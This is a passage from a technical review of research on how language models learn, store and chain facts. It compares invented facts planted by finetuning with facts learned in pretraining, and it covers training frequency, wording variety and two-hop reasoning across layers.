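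Kaplan and colleagues attribute forgetting to similarity between subjects, while Palit and colleagues also give the new answers a central role. Both could be right, since the model's vectors for the invented people presumably resembled those for real people. But when Kaplan and colleagues gave randomly named places equally unfamiliar answers, forgetting was still only about 4 points. Neither study varied subject similarity and answer overlap together while tracking recall throughout training.

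### Matching locations, different side effects

In the film study, Nief and colleagues found that the same word positions mattered whether the actors were real or invented. They measured where the models retrieved the new facts, not what happened to old ones, so this finding is compatible with the results on forgetting. A model could retrieve two kinds of planted fact at the same position even if learning one kind did far more damage to its existing knowledge.

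The film datasets also covered a narrow range of names. Even the fictional actors had names that looked like people's names, so both the real and the fictional actors are at the plausible end of Kaplan and colleagues' scale. The film study therefore doesn't show whether models would retrieve facts about random identifiers at the same positions.

Evidence about which parts of the model take up new facts is less consistent. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 real facts that it didn't know. When they trained only the feed-forward parts, the model learned 94% of the facts, about as many as when they trained all the weights. When they trained only attention, it learned 1%. In the film study, by contrast, the feed-forward parts lost much of their accuracy without attention's output projection.

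The difference may come from which weights the researchers trained. If all the weights train together, as in the film study, a fact can spread across attention and feed-forward parts, so removing either does harm. If researchers train only the feed-forward parts, anything new has to be stored there. Yet the biography model of Palit and colleagues had no feed-forward parts and still learned its pretraining facts perfectly. Where a planted fact is stored may therefore partly reflect the training set-up, and the finding may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining, when all the weights train together.

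Forgetting also makes it harder to compare planted and natural facts within one finetuned model. Researchers usually trace only facts that the model gets right. After training like that of Palit and colleagues, this rule would exclude many facts that remain in the weights, and the facts the model still gets right may be unusually robust. Tracing the natural facts before and after finetuning would show whether their apparent location had moved, and whether facts that disappear and later return use the same layers as before.

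## How often, and in how many wordings, a fact was seen

Researchers who plant facts usually give each one about the same number of training sentences, but pretraining text is much less even. In OLMo-2 13B's training text, a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than most others, according to *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026).

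A fact that appears often in natural text usually also appears in many wordings, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. Synthetic data lets researchers change one and hold the other fixed.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. The basic version had one six-sentence biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order and the full name only in the first. Other versions added more biographies in different wordings, shuffled the sentences, or replaced every pronoun with the full name.

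After this pretraining, they finetuned each model to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model trained on the basic version had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. The model trained on five shuffled and differently worded biographies per person answered 96.6% correctly.

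On the basic version, accuracy remained very low even when a model with 682 million weights was trained on each biography 1,350 times. A follow-up using a model with a billion weights and biographies of 20 million people gave similar results. Later work has tested synthetic pretraining on a model with 8 billion weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out what the models had learned. They fed in a biography, stopped just before each of the six attributes, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's vector to predict all six, including those the text had not reached. The model stayed frozen apart from a small adjustment to the token embeddings. If a probe can predict the employer before the text has given any attribute, the model must have linked the employer to the name.

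| Training text | Employer readable before any attribute |
|---|---|
| One biography | About 2% |
| Two wordings | 3.0% |
| Two wordings, full name in every sentence | 99.6% |
| Five wordings | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 99.9% |

Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. With the basic text, the probe's accuracy stayed near that level until the token just before the employer, where it reached almost 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that the model predicted the employer from the details before it, such as the birth date and university, instead of from the name. If so, a question that gives only the name lacks the details the model needs. The birth date was a partial exception. It always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of test questions about it correctly.

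A second probe used only the person's name as input, with no biography. Its accuracy closely followed accuracy on the questions.

New wordings alone helped surprisingly little. Five wordings in a fixed order raised question accuracy to 41%, while one wording with its sentences shuffled five ways raised it to 70%. Stopping the model from relying on whatever came just before seems to matter most. Shuffling does this by changing the order, and repeating the full name gives the model a direct link between the name and each attribute.

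This matters for localisation because the training text can determine whether the same fact is readable at the subject or only much later, even in the same kind of model. A researcher who patched the basic model might conclude that transformers have no enrichment pathway. However, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes only show where an attribute can be read, and the model may not use it there.

### Help from well-documented people

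Real text includes many biographies of some people and only one of others. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the pretraining data. They finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities, then tested it on the original group, who still had one biography each. Accuracy for that group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes suggested that the model now linked the original group's attributes more directly to their names.

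This result is encouraging for studies that plant facts by finetuning. An already trained model has processed varied text about many real actors, so it may attach a new co-star to an actor's name even if the new sentences are repetitive. The film datasets also use ten templates, so their wording varies somewhat. But the benefit depended on the added text being similar. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with general text from Wikipedia and books, the model still answered questions about the original group poorly.

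### Variety with exposure held equal

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) isolated the effect of varied wording in a much simpler setting. A fact was a pair of arbitrary tokens, and a template was a random process that produced filler tokens around two slots for the pair. They trained four-layer transformers on 100 facts and ten templates. Each fact appeared in one to nine templates, but about equally often overall. They tested the models on combinations of fact and template that were missing from the training data.

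Every model eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates. Models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors on new ones if the position of the slots varied between templates, and further training did not help. Low variety only slightly delayed learning when the slots stayed in the same place.

High variety also slowed learning. After 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate number of templates per fact did best, but by 16,000 steps the high-variety models had caught up. Planting is usually brief, so adding many wordings without training for longer could leave a fact half learned.

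To find which parts were responsible for the failures, Behnia and colleagues then trained new models on one template per fact, taking selected parts from a successful high-variety model and freezing them. No single frozen part restored recall, but recall improved when they froze the unembedding, which converts the final vector into word probabilities, together with either the token embeddings or the attention patterns.

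This location is unlikely to carry over to ordinary models. Each fact here links one token to another, so the input and output tables can store much of that link. A name such as "Keanu Reeves" has several tokens, which the layers in between must first combine.

### Uneven exposure during training

Frequency can also affect when a model learns to retrieve facts. In the biography experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, an eight-layer model first learned which answers were common overall. Its recall of facts about individual people then stayed near zero for a long time before rising. During this plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when predicting an attribute.

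Zucchet and colleagues tested whether attention was causing the delay. They trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model showed no plateau.

When the model saw everyone equally often, the length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Showing some people much more often shortened the plateau, presumably because the model could develop its retrieval mechanism on them and reuse it for the rest, but the model learned about the rarest people more slowly. Equal exposure therefore changes how the mechanism develops, but the experiment does not show that it changes where the finished mechanism is located.

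Models trained on natural text show a related pattern. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models of up to a billion weights on Wikipedia after labelling mentions of entities, including indirect ones such as "the team". The models learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also forgot them more often during training. They learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result with full names.

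### When a relation becomes linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, related the frequency of real facts to something measurable inside the model. They asked whether one simple formula could replace the model's computation for a whole relation:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the subject's vector at a middle layer, and o is the final-layer vector at the last word, from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject. For the relation between musicians and instruments, one pair of W and b should take Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar".

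The researchers estimated W from eight examples per relation by calculating how small changes in s would change o. They then used the formula to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Causality is the share of such edits that succeed, and the researchers treated relations scoring above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear.

They also counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. For the two OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names. The table gives a threshold for the average count per subject–object pair. Relations above that threshold had an average causality of more than 0.9.

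| Model | Weights | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |

Causality correlated more strongly with these joint counts (0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The stage of training mattered little. Relations that passed the threshold early in pretraining already had good linear maps.

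Results from the two OLMo models suggest that larger models need fewer exposures, but size can't explain why GPT-J needed twice as many as OLMo 7B. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw a conclusion. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show that a model handles a single fact differently after its thousandth mention. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

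Relations that stay non-linear matter most for localisation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples. Causality was only 44%. The model could evidently recall these facts without a single linear map from star to constellation, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

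One would expect a linear map from a middle-layer subject vector if the model has already enriched the subject with its attributes. This evidence therefore supports the three-step account of recall more strongly for common relations than for rare ones. Studies that keep only correctly answered facts probably include many common ones, so their results may best describe a model's knowledge of well-documented facts.

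Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because that would require pretraining models again with different counts. They did not study wording but speculate that it has little effect, which the biography experiments give some reason to doubt. A pair that appears together 1,000 times in natural text has probably appeared in hundreds of wordings, so the threshold may partly reflect the variety of wordings. Repeating one sentence 1,000 times in pretraining would help separate the effect of frequency from that of wording.

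### Predicting recall from size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall varies over a much wider range of models. They asked each model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, checked automatically whether the references were real and accurate, and multiplied that score by relevance. As a stand-in for how often a topic occurs in training text, they used the number of scholarly works about it. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, they fitted this formula:

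quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explains 59.9% of the variance. Model size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds 17.8 percentage points. The table applies the formula to climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and to preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

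| Model size | Predicted quality, climate change | Predicted quality, rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this fit, making a model ten times larger helps as much as making a topic about 1,650 times more frequent. Smith and colleagues extended the study to 38 models and found a positive correlation between topic frequency and quality in 37 of them. The largest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

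The models could choose which references to list, and this favours famous papers. Correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those from the version with 405 billion weights. The researchers also had no access to the training text, and references are an unusual kind of fact.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the curve arises because models store facts in overlapping directions, which makes rare facts harder to distinguish from interference, and that larger models have less interference. They measured only the models' behaviour, so the study does not show where facts are stored. A larger model could score better because it uses the same retrieval mechanism with less interference, or because it uses a different mechanism.

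### Stored but hard to recall

A model may have stored a rare fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storage from recall for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original article up to where the fact appears. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object.

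| Gemini 3 Pro, without reasoning | Facts from popular pages | Facts from little-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled, of those encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Allen-Zhu and Li's basic model had a more extreme version of this problem, since it could recite a biography but not answer questions about it. In both cases, the models produced a fact when given its original context but not when asked a short question. The parallel is only behavioural, and page views are a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text.

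In the newer study, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to the source text and more natural ones in any of 13 models. The small finetuned models, by contrast, could not complete a list with a capital they had learned from statements. The two results do not conflict, because the 13 models had much more varied training and were tested only on ordinary questions.

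### A planted fact beside a common and a rare one

The planted fact in this comparison comes from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), which trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. One was that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. If a model is trained on all the sentences 12 times, each fact appears 120 times.

For natural facts, the table uses OLMo 7B's threshold for a common fact and the stars-and-constellations average for a rare one. The spacing assumes 20 tokens per planted sentence and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

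| | Planted fact | Common natural fact | Rare natural fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A medicine and the disease it cures | A country and its largest city | A star and its constellation |
| Exposures | 120 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Wordings | 10 | Probably hundreds | Probably close to 21 |
| Average spacing | One per 3,000 tokens | One per 2 billion tokens | One per 95 billion tokens |

The planted fact falls between the other two in number of exposures, but its exposures are much closer together than either's, and more than 600,000 times as dense as the common fact's. The model has to retain a natural fact through billions of tokens of unrelated text between mentions. It needs to retain a planted fact this way only if the researchers add such gaps to the training.

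When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the planted answers collapsed, while their ability to confirm a correct answer declined more slowly. The models had also learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. So how well a model seems to have learned a planted fact depends on the test, and a model that has seen a fact too few times may recognise the answer even though researchers cannot yet trace how it retrieves it.

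How often the model has seen a fact's subject also matters. Hoibalbali appears only in the planted sentences, whereas an invented film fact about Keanu Reeves uses a name the model has seen many times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that entity frequency was the strongest predictor of whether models acquired or kept updated knowledge during continued pretraining. A model may therefore learn one planted fact better than another even after 120 exposures to each.

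None of the natural-text thresholds predicts how a model will retrieve the Hoibalbali fact. The fact's 120 exposures are well below OLMo 7B's threshold, but that threshold is for a relation built up during pretraining. A model may already have a linear map from real medicines to the diseases they treat, in which case it only needs a suitable vector at the new name. Researchers could test this by fitting the map on real medicines and applying it to planted ones. Repeating the test with 120 exposures spread over one, ten or 120 wordings would show how much the result depends on the variety of wordings.

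## Chains of two facts when one or both are invented

A model that recalls a planted fact on request may still be unable to use it as a step towards another answer. This matters for localisation because the model has to retrieve the second fact in a chain without seeing its subject's name. If Hay is Russ's spouse, a direct question about Hay's birthplace contains the name "Hay", but a question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse does not, so the model has to find the birthplace from what it has already computed about Russ.

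### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, finetuned four models on 693 triplets. Each consists of a fictional person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. They divided the triplets into two groups:

| Triplets | Two single facts | Chain, with written steps | Chain, answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
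| 450 | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 | Training | Test | Test |

The 450 triplets show the model what a direct answer to a chained question looks like. The other 243 test whether it can answer such questions directly when it has learned the facts only separately. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set has (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 examples.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could chain them when allowed to write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, all four scored at chance.

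Accuracy can miss partial progress, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the two open models' test loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. They compared it with the loss on answers shuffled between questions. The two losses stayed almost identical throughout training, which means the models gave the right city about the same probability as a wrong one.

Learning the facts in pretraining instead of finetuning doesn't remove the problem, at least in small models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For people who never appeared in a chained statement, one model recalled 97% of single facts but answered 1% of chained questions. Models with 124 million to 774 million weights gave similar results,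 and none of nine ways of adding text about other people helped. For people whose chains appeared in pretraining, accuracy reached 76% on questions left out of finetuning, but the model may have memorised those chains.

### Forcing the facts into the right order

One possible cause is the order of storage. The second lookup has to use higher layers than the first, so the chain fails if the model stores Hay's birthplace below Russ's marriage. Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. If each fact sat in a random one of L layers, the marriage would come first with probability

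P(right order) = (L − 1) / 2L

If each fact were stored in a random one of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, the marriage would lie below the birthplace, as the chain requires, 31/64 of the time, or 48%. Redundant storage would raise this figure. With copies of each fact in two different places, the chain would fail only when both copies of the birthplace lay below both copies of the marriage. That is one of six possible orders, so the model should succeed about 83% of the time. Bad ordering alone therefore predicts a success rate of around half or more, not chance.

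However, this argument depends on the facts being placed in layers at random. If finetuning put them all in the same few layers, the first lookup would usually finish too late for the second, and the success rate could fall far below half.

The researchers therefore controlled which layers of Llama 3 8B learned each set of facts. They trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 with the other layers frozen, then the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, and finally trained all layers on chained questions. They ran this cycle twice to limit forgetting. The model still failed to chain the facts, as the test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

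This is the most direct test of whether storing facts in the right locations is enough, but it has two weaknesses. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at chaining them in writing, so some of the abilities the test depends on were weaker than before. The researchers also tried only one pair of layer ranges, neither of which included the last eight layers.

They also tried to make the model work out the bridge entity. An extra training term trained the layer-10 vector at the end of a description such as "Russ's spouse" to predict "Hay" or resemble the token vector for "Hay". The model learned this for the training triplets but not for the test triplets, and chained answers did not improve.

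### Facts in the same document or prompt

Llama 3 8B could answer some chained questions directly once Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a triplet into the same training document, with the marriage fact first. It could also do so without finetuning when the prompt contained the two facts along with those of ten other triplets.

A model that succeeds after training on both facts in the same document isn't necessarily performing two lookups. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, training can link the two directly. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves that, in a simplified model, training on A→B and B→C separately does not produce A→C, which is consistent with this reading. Joining them in one sequence may produce it.

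Accuracy also depended on the text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's height and hobbies did little harm, but facts about other triplets lowered accuracy, and ten of them reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss was still better than chance, which it was not when the two facts were in separate documents.

When facts are in the prompt, attention can read them from the text, so the model needn't retrieve them from its weights. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models correctly answered at least 94% of questions that chained up to three facts from the prompt about invented names, but only 37% to 64% of questions that chained two real facts from memory. But *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) found that models with 8 billion weights barely beat guessing on a simple chain stated in the prompt.

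### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues showed that language models can chain two facts without writing out the intermediate step when the second fact is real, although the models failed completely when both were invented. They taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had already learned who created Scala in pretraining.

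They built 17 datasets of this kind, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the chained questions directly.

The 20% needs a reference point, because a model that doesn't know who created Scala can't be expected to complete the chain. If knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, the model knows both in

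0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64

of cases. Independence hardly matters here, since with these two rates the overlap has to lie between 0.64 and 0.65. The model therefore achieved 0.20 / 0.64, or roughly a third of what was possible.

Even a third is probably generous, because some questions are easy to guess. A model that knows only that the question is about a programming language might name a common type of language and be right. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran a version of this benchmark with 18 datasets and measured accuracy before the model had learned the invented facts. Llama 3 8B scored 8% then and 17% after ordinary finetuning, and 67% when the question named the real entity. As a share of the possible improvement, finetuning achieved

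(0.17 − 0.08) / (0.67 − 0.08) ≈ 0.15

Models also fail on most chains in which only one fact is invented. They still do better on these than on fully invented chains, though accuracy varied widely with the type of entity. Balesni and colleagues report that differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing do not explain the difference.

### Early layers for the first fact, late layers for the second

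Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact in their mixed chains. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, which first appeared in 2024, tested both positions, using 20 fictional names and 20 real cities:

- **Invented first fact:** the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and must work out which language people speak in his city.
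- **Invented second fact:** the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and must name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensō-ji temple.

They finetuned the 32-layer OLMo 7B while freezing either its first 24 layers or its last eight. In a variant, they trained every layer and then reset some to their original weights. Each score is the correct answer's average rank among the dataset's possible answers, with 0 being perfect. Randomly ordering 20 answers would give 9.5.

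| Layers kept at their original weights | Invented first fact: recall | Invented first fact: chain | Invented second fact: recall | Invented second fact: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
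| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

The model recalled every planted fact whichever group of layers was frozen, so a one-hop test would have found no difference between the two models. But facts in the first 24 layers were useful mainly as the first step of a chain, and facts in the last eight mainly as the second. Where a planted fact is stored can therefore greatly affect what the model can do with it.

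The locations agree with earlier work on single facts. Feng and colleagues scored how much the weight changes in each part contributed to the chained answer. For an invented first fact, the important changes were in early and middle feed-forward parts at the person's name, close to the early site that Meng and colleagues found with natural facts. For an invented second fact, they were in late feed-forward parts at the last word, with some in attention. In the film experiments, Nief and colleagues also found that recall at the last word depended on late feed-forward parts and part of attention, mostly in the last quarter of the layers (the last eight in OLMo).

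These results also give a reason to doubt the forced-storage experiment. Balesni and colleagues put the second facts into layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model. In OLMo, second facts were of little use in chains unless the layers above 24 could learn them. The comparison isn't exact, because the two models differ and OLMo could also use layers below 12. But the forced-storage result shows only that one arrangement with the facts in the correct order was not enough. The second facts may still have been stored in layers that were too early.

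Ranking is also an easier test than producing an answer. A rank of 0 means that "Japanese" was more likely than the other languages on the list, but not necessarily the model's most likely next word. This may partly explain why chains from an invented first fact look nearly perfect here but succeed only about 20% of the time in the work of Balesni and colleagues. Another possible reason is that a large city's language is a more familiar fact than the creator of Scala.

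### Why the order of training matters

Feng and colleagues also propose that a model learns to use new facts in chains when its training text states a consequence of a fact it has already learned. The model can then reduce its loss by retrieving the stored fact and adding a step, and the weights that do this will also work on later facts. If the consequence comes before the fact, the model has nothing to retrieve and can only memorise the consequence.

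To test this, they gave each city an arbitrary animal and used two nonsense verbs. If "John Doe dax Tokyo" and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe wug the tiger". OLMo trained on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the "dax" sentences for 20 new people.

The model could usually infer the new people's animals when it had learned the facts before their consequences, or the two mixed together. It did much worse when the consequences came first, even though it had learned the same sentences. It still did somewhat better than chance in that case, which the proposal doesn't explain.

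They also took the weight change produced while the model learned the consequences and added it to a copy trained on reshuffled facts. The average rank of the animals implied by the reshuffled facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with only 8.38 when the weight change came from training on the consequences alone. The first weight change therefore contained a reusable step from city to animal, along with some memorised answers.

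Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same effects of training order and weight transfer, but the effects were weaker and depended more on training settings.

### A small model trained only on symbols

In ordinary language models, nobody knows which facts pretraining has already chained together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, removed this uncertainty by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on symbols. Their data had 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts. The model learned all the single facts, but 5% of them never appeared in the 273,600 chains in its training set.

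They tested four kinds of new chain. The table also includes results for a looped design, described below, on symbols and on real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

| First fact used in training chains? | Second fact used in training chains? | Standard model | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | About 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
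| Yes | No | Near 0% | 97% | 79% |
| No | No | Near 0% | 84% | 66% |

The standard model could use a fact that had appeared only on its own in training as the first step of a chain, but not as the second.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to a division of work between the layers. In a chained question, by layer 5 the bridge entity was readable at the position of the first relation. Layers 6 to 8 then had to combine it with the second relation to find the answer. In a direct question, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only converted it into an output. A single linear map could do nearly all of this conversion.

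The researchers confirmed the difference by blocking attention to the earlier position in layers 6 to 8. Accuracy on chained questions fell almost to zero, while direct questions were hardly affected. So training on a single fact teaches the lower layers to look it up, but the second step of a chain requires the upper layers to do so. They have learned to do this only for facts that came second in a training chain.

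For localisation, this means that a correct map of one-hop retrieval can miss the layers that matter when the same fact completes a chain.

The researchers tested their diagnosis by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors. This substantially improved performance on the failed chains. Their main remedy was the looped design, in which the upper half of the model reuses the weights of the lower half, so any lookup the lower layers learn is also available higher up. Sharing weights also pushed the model toward representing a bridge entity the same way whether it had read the name or worked it out. The cosine similarity between the layer 5 vector for a worked-out entity and the layer 1 vector for a named one rose from about 0 to 0.81.

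The looped model on Wikidata also learned its facts from scratch, and those facts came from an unusually dense part of the database. Standard language models such as Llama do not share weights between layers, so researchers can't simply apply the remedy to them after pretraining.

### The bridge entity as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues had suggested a related cause. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning Hay's birthplace trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in the training makes the model's output and input representations of "Hay" match. Written reasoning avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it back.

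Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested this in small models trained on symbols. They took the vector a model had computed for a bridge entity and inserted it where the entity's name would normally go. The model couldn't continue the chain from it. When they added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, the model began to complete chains it had never seen. They argue that pretrained models already have such a link for real entities, because ordinary text requires them to repeat names.

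With the repair, accuracy was close to perfect when each subject took part in one chain, but fell steadily as the number grew to nine. Lin and colleagues also found that, in their simplest model, the extra examples created a direct association from the subject to the final answer. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a model went through the bridge entity.

Shi found a similar mismatch in pretrained models after finetuning, this time with real bridge entities. If a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, its vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of" that person should resemble its vector for Japan. In Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary finetuning left it about as far from the vector for Japan as before. Replacing that one vector with the original model's vector for the new country raised accuracy on chained questions from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about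 55%. The second lookup still worked but had been receiving the wrong input.

Shi then added a training term that pulls the two vectors together:

added loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the vector at the end of the description in the model being trained, and e is the original model's vector for the entity's name in a neutral sentence. With this term, Llama 3 8B answered 49% of the half-invented chains, compared with 17% after ordinary finetuning, which is 69% of the possible improvement. The two extra training terms from Balesni and colleagues, which use the entity's output word or its raw token vector as the target, reached at most 22%.

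### Which explanation fits which result

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The second fact is in layers that are too early | OLMo's results with frozen layers | Why fully invented chains showed no success at all, if placement was random |
| The bridge entity's output and input forms don't match | The failure of fully invented chains, and the gains in Shi's and Lin and colleagues' experiments | Why ordinary finetuning makes some half-invented chains work and not others |
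| The upper layers never learned to look up the second fact | The symbolic results, and the failures of Karmim and colleagues' models | Why OLMo could use an invented mayor as a second fact |
| Training linked the first entity directly to the answer | Success with both facts in one document | Success when the two facts were learned separately |

The symbolic study predicts that a model can't use a second fact in a chain if it learned that fact only in isolation. This fits the failure with Russ and Hay, and also the success with animals, since every city's animal had appeared in training as the end of a chain. But OLMo could to some extent use its invented mayors at the end of a chain, even though it had learned them only as single facts. A large pretrained model may already have a general mechanism in its upper layers for finding a city's mayor, which a small model trained on symbols would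 lack.

In the finetuning results, chains worked at least partly when the bridge entity was real, such as Tokyo or Scala, and failed when it was invented and the facts were in separate documents. This suggests that the invented bridge causes the failure, not the number of planted facts. But Balesni and colleagues changed both at once, because inventing the spouse meant also inventing the spouse's birthplace. Planting one fact on each side of a real bridge entity would separate the two explanations. For example, a model could learn from one document that a fictional person's favourite programming language is a real one, and from another that this language has an invented mascot.

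A missing link between input and output also can't fully explain the result for Russ and Hay. "Hay" is an ordinary word that Llama had processed and produced many times before finetuning, so the model must already have had some link between the word as input and as output. But it had no prior knowledge of Hay as a person. No one has tried Shi's method on such chains, and it would need a different target, since the original model has no useful representation of the fictional Hay to copy.

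The training recipe may also matter. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo learned the planted facts equally well at two learning rates, but used them in chains much less successfully at the higher one. They did not compare where the model stored the facts at each rate, so it is unclear whether the higher rate put them in the wrong layers or in the right layers but in a form the rest of the model couldn't use.

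## Multi-hop questions about real people and places

Models can sometimes chain two facts they learned in pretraining, but Balesni and colleagues found that models could not chain two invented facts learned separately. Questions about real facts therefore give researchers successful answers to trace. However, the model may have reached those answers through a shortcut, a risk that invented facts avoid.

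### One hop after another

In the usual account, a model answers a two-hop question by recalling the two facts in order. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", its lower layers identify John Lennon at the word "Imagine". Attention then carries the result to "is", where higher layers look up Lennon's spouse.

Some of the clearest support comes from small models trained on symbols. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for a bridge entity with one that the model had computed for the same entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model answered correctly after this swap increasingly often, and its accuracy on new chains rose at the same time. It failed when they inserted random noise instead, so it evidently uses the bridge vector to find the answer.

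Biran and colleagues looked for the same sequence in six pretrained models, using 82,020 two-hop questions built from Wikidata with handwritten templates. They read the models' vectors with Patchscopes, a method that gets the model to describe its own vector in words:

1. Run the question and save the vector at one word and one layer.
2. Run a second prompt, which lists three names with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x".
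3. Replace the vector at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

If the model then writes "John Lennon", the saved vector counts as containing John Lennon. The researchers inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and recorded the lowest layer of the original question from which they could decode an entity. The table shows the share of correctly answered questions for which decoding worked, and the average lowest layer.

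| Model | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |

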